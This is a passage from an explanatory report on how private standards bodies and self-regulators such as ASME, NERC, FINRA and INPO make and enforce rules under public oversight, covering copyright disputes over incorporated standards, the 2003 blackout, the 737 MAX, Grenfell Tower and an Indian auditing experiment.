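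The court decided that it could. A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law", because the Commission requests it, supervises it and gives it legal effect. But the court also held that Irish judges did not have to use the standard's tests, or its presumption, to decide whether the supplier had broken the contract.

If a standard is part of EU law, the Commission has more reason to worry about its content. After the judgment, it checked drafts more strictly and began citing standards through formal legal decisions. Industry groups complained that this delayed the citation of finished standards. The delay matters most when a law takes effect before its standards are ready, because firms must comply without the easiest way to show their compliance. Newer EU laws, including the AI Act, let the Commission write its own common specifications if standards bodies don't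 produce suitable standards.

### Private committees and public power

One objection is that unelected people are making the law. A manufacturer on an ASME committee can help write a rule that binds its competitors, and voters can't remove that manufacturer from the committee. US courts limit such arrangements through the private nondelegation doctrine, which restricts how much government power a legislature can give to private parties.

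The main precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some businesses power over their rivals. Congress then passed a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The court upheld that law in 1940 because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

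The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company estimates how much money the government needs for its telephone and internet subsidies, and telecoms firms pay charges based on that estimate. The court allowed the arrangement by six votes to three because the company advises and the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

Defenders of incorporation by reference can make a similar case. A standards body offers a text, and an agency decides after public comment whether to adopt it. The agency adopts one edition, so the standards body can't change the law by revising its text later. A rule that automatically adopted every later edition would be harder to defend. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a state law that required wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, which the legislature had neither written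 nor reprinted. Illinois avoids part of that problem by excluding later editions of the boiler code. Some US regulators use a different arrangement, in which a private body writes rules for its industry and the regulator approves each one.

An agency's power to reject a standard addresses the constitutional question better than the practical one, because the agency may have no staff who can tell whether it should. The NRC's engineers read the ASME code closely enough to object to a change in pipe clamps, but a city council that adopts a model building code is unlikely to examine every standard the code cites. Philadelphia adopted the International Building Code, which relies on ASTM standards for steel and aluminium, so two private organisations shaped the rules before the city voted. The NRC avoided this kind of chain when it incorporated the 1991 standard for reactor safety systems, by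 stating that it was not approving the other standards cited there.

An agency that wrote every rule itself would still depend on industry, because it would need companies' test data and experience. A stronger protection is an agency with its own experts and a record of sometimes rejecting standards. Recognition and presumption of conformity add another protection, because a firm that thinks a committee favoured its competitors can try to comply with the law without following the standard.

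### Paying to read the law

Another objection is that people may have to buy a copy of the rules they must obey. US law requires an incorporated standard to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. In 2012, petitioners asked the Office of the Federal Register to approve only standards that anyone could read online for free. The Office refused, arguing that Congress had not given it that power and that the requirement might force agencies to write their own standards, contrary to the NTTAA. It also declined to define who counts as affected.

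Anyone can inspect the standards incorporated into the nuclear rules at the NRC's library in Maryland, by appointment, or at the National Archives. This makes the standards technically available, but it is little help to people far away, such as a plant worker in Arizona. Many standards bodies now let people read incorporated standards online, often without letting them print or copy the text. The Office of Management and Budget encourages online access, particularly while the public is commenting on a proposed rule, but an agency can still use a standard that isn't free.

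Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group that publishes legal documents, went further and posted whole standards without permission. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013. The main issue was fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that the group's free, non-commercial posting of incorporated standards was fair use.

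Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), in *IBR and Fair Use*, criticised that decision for underestimating the financial damage to standards bodies and warned that commercial publishers might also rely on it. A commercial publisher did so in April 2026, in ASTM's case against UpCodes, which runs a searchable library of building codes. UpCodes had posted ten ASTM standards that the 2018 International Building Code incorporates. Anyone with a free account can read them, while subscribers pay for extras such as notes, bookmarks and AI tools.

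ASTM asked for an order to take the standards down during the lawsuit. The trial court refused, and a federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises its reasoning on the four factors:

| Factor | The court's view |
|---|---|
| Purpose | UpCodes tells people what the law is, while ASTM tells industry what good practice is. This favours UpCodes, even though it makes money |
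| Nature of the work | Standards are factual, and incorporation into law weakens their copyright protection further. This favours UpCodes |
| Amount copied | UpCodes copied everything, but people need the whole standard to comply. This favours UpCodes |
| Effect on the market | The evidence is incomplete, so this favours neither side |

The ruling is preliminary, so ASTM could still win if it shows at trial that free copies are seriously reducing its sales. According to LawNext, ASTM gets about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, but the court did not know how much of that comes from standards incorporated into law. Nine of the ten standards in the case were out of date. An engineer who wants current practice has to buy ASTM's new edition, even though the legal requirement is in the old one.

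Slow legal adoption therefore protects some of the standards bodies' income. If governments adopted every new edition immediately, the free legal copy would match the one on sale, and the bodies could lose much more income. Measures that keep the law up to date could worsen the funding problem.

The EU's highest court reached a similar result on different grounds. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in releasing them. Relying on *James Elliott*, it reasoned that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, people need to be able to read them to know their rights and duties.

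The judgment was about access to documents the Commission holds, and the court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. The judgment still worried ISO and the IEC, because many European standards reproduce their texts. Later in 2024, they sued the Commission to stop it releasing standards based on their work.

Many US standards bodies want Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which has supporters from both parties in the House and Senate. Under the bill, a standards body would keep its copyright in a standard incorporated into law if it made the text free to read and search online. Gesmer and Updegrove support the idea but think the current draft wouldn't work, because UpCodes could accept that ASTM's copyright is valid and still win on fair use, which the bill doesn't mention. They want Congress to rule out that defence when a standards body meets the posting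 requirements, though they accept that this could raise constitutional questions.

Letting people read standards for free would meet the basic need to know the law, but it wouldn't let a journalist publish a whole standard to criticise it, or a company build a tool that compares requirements across cities. Opponents of the bill want to keep fair use because such uses require some freedom to copy.

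The standards bodies' strongest argument is that their work needs funding. Volunteers write most of the text, but the bodies need staff to run committees, handle appeals and publish revisions. The appeals court in the UpCodes case accepted that a large loss of income could leave the public with fewer updated safety standards. But the money does not have to come from sales. Governments could pay for a licence when they adopt a standard, at taxpayers' expense. Companies could pay higher membership fees, which would make the standards body more dependent on them. The IETF already publishes its internet standards for free, but it gets much of its funding from the Internet Society, which earns money from .org web addresses.

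## Private rule-making under a regulator: NERC and FINRA

The US electricity and securities industries have private rule-makers with much more power than an ordinary standards body. Firms must follow their rules, and the rule-makers can punish firms that don't. In each industry, a federal agency reviews the rules and hears appeals.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes rules for the high-voltage power grid, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for stockbrokers, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nuclear plant operators also have a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but no agency approves its standards and it can't fine anyone.

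| | ASME | NERC | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Companies that own, run or use the high-voltage grid | Brokerage firms and their staff | Nobody by law, but every US nuclear operator belongs |
| Who approves the rules | Its own committees | FERC | SEC | INPO itself |
| Strongest penalty | Loss of its stamp | Fines of over $1 million a day | Expulsion from the industry | Loss of membership, which puts insurance at risk |

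### Voluntary rules for the power grid

In November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The electric utilities responded by founding NERC on June 1, 1968, according to NERC's timeline. NERC published voluntary criteria for running the grid. First and Faugust (2025) write in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that the system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Each utility had a reason to care about its neighbours because a failure on one network can spread to the next within seconds. After New York City lost power in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose its own voluntary standards, but it never proposed any.

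Peer pressure became less reliable in the 1990s, when utilities had to open their power lines to competitors. A company that saved money on training or tree trimming could now gain an advantage over one that didn't. In January 1997, after outages in the western states the previous summer, NERC's board voted unanimously to require its regional councils to comply with its policies. Public Utilities Fortnightly quoted NERC's explanation that "peer pressure will not be sufficient".

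NERC still had no legal power to enforce the policies, so it helped draft legislation to provide it. The draft borrowed heavily from the way the SEC supervises self-regulation in the stock market, and its supporters included utilities, large electricity customers and Enron. Several bills in Congress contained the text, but none passed. Meanwhile, NERC replaced its 47-member board with ten independent members, and seven of its ten regional councils signed or agreed to sign contracts that allowed fines, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions*.

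### The blackout of August 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on August 14, 2003, an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, in some places for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the US cost.

The failures began in northern Ohio, on the network of a utility called FirstEnergy. Just before 3:05 p.m., the grid there could still have coped with any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a major power line sagged into a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and shut down. NERC's policies gave operators 30 minutes to get the system ready for another failure. But FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working and its operators hadn't noticed, so they did nothing. Two more major lines hit trees within 40 minutes. The remaining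 lines overloaded, and the failures spread as far as New York.

NERC's investigators found seven violations of NERC policies. FirstEnergy committed four of them and MISO, the region's grid coordinator, committed two. MISO shared the seventh with PJM, its neighbour to the east. NERC could not fine any of them. Under the voluntary system, a company that failed a NERC audit did not have to fix the problem.

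Penalties alone might not have prevented the blackout, because some of the policies were too vague to enforce. One required MISO and PJM to have procedures for coordinating in an emergency but didn't specify what these should contain, so investigators couldn't identify exactly what the violation was. NERC had no specific requirements for tree trimming. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed the weak standards at least as much on the industry members who drafted and voted on them as on NERC.

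### Making the rules enforceable

Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in August 2005, using the industry's draft almost word for word. FERC certified NERC the following year as the organisation that would write and enforce the standards. FERC can approve a standard, send it back (a "remand"), or order NERC to write one on a particular problem, but it can't write the text itself. The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition.

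FERC explained how it would use these powers in Order 672, issued in February 2006. A standard had to state clearly who must do what and how to tell whether they had done it. It didn't have to require the best practice in the industry, but it couldn't be the "lowest common denominator". FERC accepted ANSI's consensus process as one reasonable way to write standards, but refused to presume that a standard was good enough because it had come through that process.

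NERC submitted 107 standards, most of which companies were already following voluntarily. In Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), FERC approved 83 and held the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. It also told NERC to improve 56 of the 83. Rejecting a flawed standard would have left nothing in its place, so FERC made it binding first and ordered the changes separately. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, count more than 330 detailed instructions in the order.

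One of the 83 standards covered tree trimming. Owners of lines carrying at least 200,000 volts had to keep a documented trimming programme, maintain minimum distances between trees and wires, and set their own inspection schedules. FERC had proposed extending the standard to lower-voltage lines that mattered to the wider grid and setting a minimum frequency for inspections.

Companies objected to both. Progress Energy, a utility in the Carolinas and Florida, argued that a national minimum could be too lax for wet forests and wasteful in deserts. FERC gave way and told NERC to have its auditors, with expert help, judge whether each company's schedule suited local conditions. It conceded less on voltage, where regional bodies already had the power to add important lower-voltage lines to the standard but none had done so. FERC left the details to NERC but ruled out any change that would reduce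 the number of lines covered.

Trees have not caused a cascading blackout since. The worst tree-related outage in that time, in 2007, affected about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust accept that this may be partly luck.

Six regional bodies do most of NERC's enforcement, using audits, spot checks and companies' own reports of violations. In 2025 the maximum fine was $1,584,648 per violation per day, although NERC's guidelines set a limit of about $1.29 million. Companies can appeal to FERC. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout that began after an engineer switched off protective equipment without telling the control room.

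### A standard that kept failing its ballot

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. A team of mostly industry engineers writes a draft and publishes it for comment. Interested parties then vote in groups, such as transmission owners, generating companies and large customers. Each group with at least ten voters has equal weight, so 200 generating companies can't outvote ten large customers. A draft normally needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. NERC's board then decides whether to send it to FERC.

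This gave the industry a way to delay changes it didn't want. NERC had said in 2007 that most standards would take 12 months to write, but the average was almost 22. After three years it had dealt with only about 15% of the instructions in Order 693. In one case, voters had blocked a change indefinitely. Companies complained that FERC was dictating technical details and taking too much of their engineers' time. In 2010 FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures, on the grounds that NERC had to respond to every instruction, though it could choose how. Under a rule adopted the next year, NERC's board can hold a conference and a new vote that needs only 60% support, or have a compliant draft written if the voters won't approve one.

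NERC's board first used that rule in 2024, for a standard on solar and wind farms. These connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can shut down after a brief fault elsewhere on the grid. NERC had described at least a dozen events in which many inverters cut their output at once. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards that would keep inverters running, with the first due in November 2024.

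The draft failed several ballots because voters couldn't agree on which existing equipment to exempt. With the deadline approaching, the board invoked its special powers and NERC held a conference in September 2024. The drafters revised the text based on what they heard there, and it then passed an ordinary ballot. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in July 2025, 21 months after asking for it. The threat of being overruled may have helped voters compromise, although the conference also produced useful technical advice.

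NERC has since loosened its ties to the consensus system. In 2023 FERC let NERC drop its own requirement to keep ANSI accreditation, which NERC said no longer added to reliability. NERC's board can now also order a standard in "extraordinary circumstances" without an instruction from FERC.

### Cold weather

Legal powers do little to reduce a hazard that nobody makes a priority. In February 2011, freezing weather shut down power plants across the southwestern United States. NERC began work on a standard but abandoned it after a committee ranked extreme weather a low priority in 2013. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". NERC relied on voluntary guidelines and training until 2018. A 2019 survey found that a third of generating companies still had no provisions for winter weather.

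NERC restarted the project after another freeze in 2018, but no standard was ready when a much worse one hit Texas in February 2021. Operators had to make the largest deliberate power cuts in US history to stop the whole grid from collapsing, and hundreds of people died. Frozen gas wells and processing plants, which NERC has no authority over, contributed to the crisis by cutting off fuel to power stations.

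In August 2021 FERC approved the first standards, which required power plant owners to prepare plans for cold weather, inspect their equipment every year and train staff. In February 2023 it approved a stricter set that included measures to protect equipment from freezing. But it objected that owners of existing plants had five years to comply and could decide for themselves whether they qualified for an exemption, and it gave NERC a year to tighten both provisions. In January 2025 NERC's board used its special powers again to finish the revisions, almost 14 years after the 2011 freeze.

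FERC could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011, so it was partly at fault for the delay. The arrangement depends on the regulator looking for missing rules as well as reviewing those it receives.

### How FINRA works

Brokers have a longer history of self-regulation. In 1934, Congress left stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the new SEC as a check on them. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts that an early SEC chairman said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door". A 1938 law extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. The private bodies didn't always do their job well, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change their rules. FINRA took over from two of these bodies in 2007.

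FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and almost any firm that wants to deal in securities with the public has to join. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from the industry and is nearly as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC. A significant change, such as a new duty for brokers, goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change, such as a correction to a form or an adjustment to a routine procedure, takes effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend it within 60 days.

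FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and investigate possible violations. If FINRA brings a case, a hearing panel decides it. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or order it to repay customers. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA can close a brokerage by expelling it, which raises the question of how much power a private body may have. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, of misusing customers' money and charging unreasonable fees. A hearing panel ruled against Alpine in March 2022 and ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million and stop these practices. In April 2023, FINRA began a fast-track case to expel the firm, alleging more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's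 Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

By then Alpine had sued, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional whether it was public or private. If FINRA is part of the government, the Constitution requires its officers to be appointed differently. If it is private, it can't exercise government power without enough supervision. Critics raise the same nondelegation objection against incorporated standards.

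In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, agreed with Alpine only that FINRA could not expel it through the fast-track process until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled firm must shut down at once, so the court said a later review would be a "largely academic exercise", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact, as Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) explains. FINRA changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion takes effect only after SEC review.

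The case went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on April 23, 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims because FINRA is a private body and "is subordinate to the SEC". The remaining claim was that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial, and she ruled that Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that Alpine planned to appeal.

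The jury question may be the more serious threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks fines for securities fraud. In June 2026 another appeals court ruled against a firm's owner who claimed that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the judges raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). The appointments question isn't settled either. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, asked the appeals court in Washington to cancel FINRA penalties, arguing that no constitutional officeholder had appointed FINRA's hearing officers (WLF, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, 2026).

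### Are these bodies accountable?

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) quotes critics who call self-regulatory organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Voters can't remove FINRA's directors, and people FINRA investigates don't have the protection against self-incrimination that they would have in a government case. Some critics also think FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects.

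Industry influence is another concern. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing these dealers, and the SEC responded by requiring it to put more outsiders on its governing board.

The usual reply is that the public agency makes the final decision. The SEC can reject or change FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties, and courts can review what the SEC does. Thomas adds that the SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives and repeatedly concluded that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC is partly judging its own system, though it would also have to find the staff to replace FINRA.

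This reply works better for rules than for enforcement. Outsiders can comment on a major rule before it binds anyone, but an accusation can damage a firm long before the SEC sees the case. In a 2026 lawsuit, Boustead Securities claimed that FINRA's public complaint alone can cut off a firm's access to the market, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026). Reviewing cases earlier would help but would take time and public money. Frazier sees this tradeoff as the basic problem with the model, which also affects proposals for a FINRA for AI. Each added layer of government review makes the private body more accountable but also slower and more like an ordinary agency.

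### The nuclear operators' private inspections

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. The industry founded INPO that December, partly to share such lessons.

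About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the reports confidential so that employees will speak openly. A public interest group sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for some INPO reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold them.

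In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives the grades of every company's plants, by name. An executive with a poor grade sat among peers who knew that his plant could ruin them all. The industry's own insurance company, which covers damage to the plants, adds financial pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering the grades when it sets premiums.

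Embarrassment did not always work. INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's private pressure depends on a regulator that can close a plant.

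It also depended on executives' shared fear after Three Mile Island that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant. The law gave them a financial reason to worry too. If an accident costs more than the plant's own $500 million of private liability insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, currently up to more than $150 million per reactor. Most of the companies were also regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they could show their mistakes to other companies' engineers without losing customers.

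Even with those advantages, INPO could miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, by then run by a FirstEnergy subsidiary, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the government had been inspecting the plant for years.

Brokers have less reason to watch one another this closely. Fraud at one firm rarely puts its competitors out of business and may send them customers, so FINRA has to rely more on its own examiners and penalties.

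## Checking compliance and measuring whether it reduces harm

FINRA employs its own examiners, but many standards bodies employ none. ISO, for example, has published more than 25,000 standards but does not certify anyone against them. Customers and governments that want to know whether a firm follows a standard usually rely on a chain of other organisations, many of them private businesses.

### Who checks and who pays

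| Checker | What it verifies | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| The maker itself | Its own product or process meets the standard | The maker |
| Testing laboratory | How a sample performed in a particular test | The maker |
| Certifier | The product or management system meets the whole standard | The maker |
| Accreditor | The laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial | The laboratory or certifier |
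| Regulator | The product or firm complies with the law | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |

Buyers can easily read too much into any one of these checks. A laboratory's test report on a smoke alarm covers only the alarm the maker sent. The certifier reads that report and may visit the factory to see whether the alarms on the production line match the sample. An accreditor, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), reads some of the certifier's files and watches its staff at work, but it doesn't test smoke alarms. There are also standards for the checkers, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers of AI management systems.

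Every outside checker in the table except the regulator gets its money from the organisation it checks, so a maker can switch to a more lenient laboratory or certifier. Certifiers have reasons to be strict, since a scandal could make their certificates worthless and end their accreditation. International rules also bar them from advising a firm on the management system they will audit, but the firm still pays for the audit.

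Regulators tend to let makers declare that their own products comply when a failure would do little harm, and to require an independent check when a failure would be dangerous or hard to put right. In the United States, the maker of a computer monitor can declare that it doesn't cause too much radio interference, but a mobile phone, which is designed to transmit, needs a certificate from an outside body. Independent checks cost money and delay sales, so requiring them for everything would hurt small firms most.

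### ASME's authorised inspectors

A company needs a three-year certificate from ASME before it can put ASME's mark on its pressure vessels. Reviewers visit the workshop, read the quality manual and watch the staff demonstrate that they follow it. The company must also sign a contract with an authorised inspection agency, often part of an insurance group. The agency employs the inspector, who must pass an examination and hold a commission from the National Board, an organisation of chief inspectors. With narrow exceptions, the inspector can't work for the company that makes the vessel.

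For the 200 psi vessel in the earlier example, the inspector compares the steel mill's certificate with the grade on the drawing, checks that the welders have passed their tests, and reviews the X-rays of the sample joints. The inspector also watches the gauge as the maker fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure to 260 psi. If everything is in order, the inspector signs a data report and the maker stamps the vessel.

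The maker remains responsible for the design. The inspector has to confirm that someone did the calculations but doesn't have to redo them. An arithmetic mistake could therefore go unnoticed unless it made the wall thin enough to stretch or leak during the water test.

ASME lets manufacturers make some small pressure vessels, such as those of up to five cubic feet and 250 psi, without having an inspector check each one. Instead, the inspection agency reviews the manufacturer's quality system every year.

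The maker pays the agency, which creates the usual conflict of interest, but several things limit it. Most of the checks have a clear pass mark, and an inspector who signs a false report could lose their commission. In many states another inspector will examine the vessel again once it is in use. An insurer that would have to pay for an explosion also has a direct reason to be careful, although the agency in the factory may not be the company that insures the finished vessel.

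### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own staff. A unit of roughly 1,500 Boeing employees approved designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, supervised by an FAA office of about 40 people. ASME's rules would not normally let a boiler manufacturer's own employees act as its inspectors in this way.

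Boeing first designed MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two crashes, to move the aircraft's horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but some of the engineers certifying the aircraft did not. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

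The checking clearly failed, but the rules were also inadequate. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model such as the 737, whose basic design dated from the 1960s.

The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would handle the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the accidents, the crews had to deal with the movement and the alarms at the same time. An independent engineer who understood the new version of MCAS might have asked for a more realistic test, or questioned Boeing's decision to rate the hazard as only "major".

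Boeing's delegated staff also had to enforce the FAA's rules against their own employer. In a 2016 internal survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve such staff individually and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

Two months later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General said it still wasn't clear that the FAA could spot future safety problems at the unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was also still short of engineers. Ending delegation would make that shortage much worse, and Boeing's engineers often know an aircraft better than any outsider. But delegation depends on the regulator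 keeping enough expertise to recognise which decisions it shouldn't delegate.

### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire that started in a fridge spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment finished the year before had covered the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a highly flammable plastic (BBC, *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*). A public inquiry published its final report in September 2024.

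The government guidance was inadequate. It let builders use external panels rated "Class 0", a rating that depended mostly on how flames spread over the surface and how much heat a small sample gave off, so a panel with a metal face could do well even if its core would burn fiercely in a real fire. In 2001 a large test for the government showed panels of this type burning violently, but officials neither published the results nor tightened the guidance.

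Arconic, the manufacturer, sold the panels for builders to rivet on flat or fold into shallow boxes called cassettes. Grenfell had cassettes, which the inquiry called "extremely dangerous" and by far the largest contributor to the fire, according to Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released*. The inquiry found that Arconic had hidden very poor fire test results from certifiers and the public, but Arconic denies misleading anyone.

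The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier, issued a certificate for the panels in January 2008. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* records that Arconic sent a copy to the cladding contractor in April 2014 to support the panels' use on the tower, and kept using the certificate to market them until after the fire. A contractor who relied on it could not easily have discovered the missing test results.

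The tower's main insulation, made by Celotex, had a different problem. The test could detect the danger, but Celotex manipulated it and the testing laboratory failed to stop this. Celotex built a test wall in early 2014, and it failed. For the next test the company added fire-resistant boards that it later left out of its marketing, so the wall that passed wasn't the one it advertised. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that had become a private company, ran both tests. The inquiry's chairman wrote that BRE "was complicit in that strategy", as quoted in the NZ Herald.

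Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* lists the BBA, BRE and Local Authority Building Control, which had also certified insulation, among the organisations the Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised. The inquiry thought the BBA had failed to balance its need to keep customers happy against its duty to be rigorous. In a chapter on UKAS, the accreditor that was supposed to notice such weaknesses, the inquiry concluded that UKAS's assessments weren't thorough enough and relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed.

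More checkers would not have helped much if each had trusted the documents it received from the one before. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also take over testing and certifying products. In February 2025 the British government agreed to create the regulator but refused to give it those tasks, because it would then have to supervise certificates it had issued itself. Private companies will continue to certify building products.

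### Changing who pays the auditor

Both cases suggest that checkers are lenient with the companies that pay them, but neither can show how much effect the payment has. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured that effect with an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently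 weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half to use a new system, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
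- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these "back-checks" earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also made back-checks at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. The auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

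| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the drop can't be explained by better auditors choosing to join it.

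A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories affect this result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

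The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest reports exposed those factories to the most severe penalties. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of its actions, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

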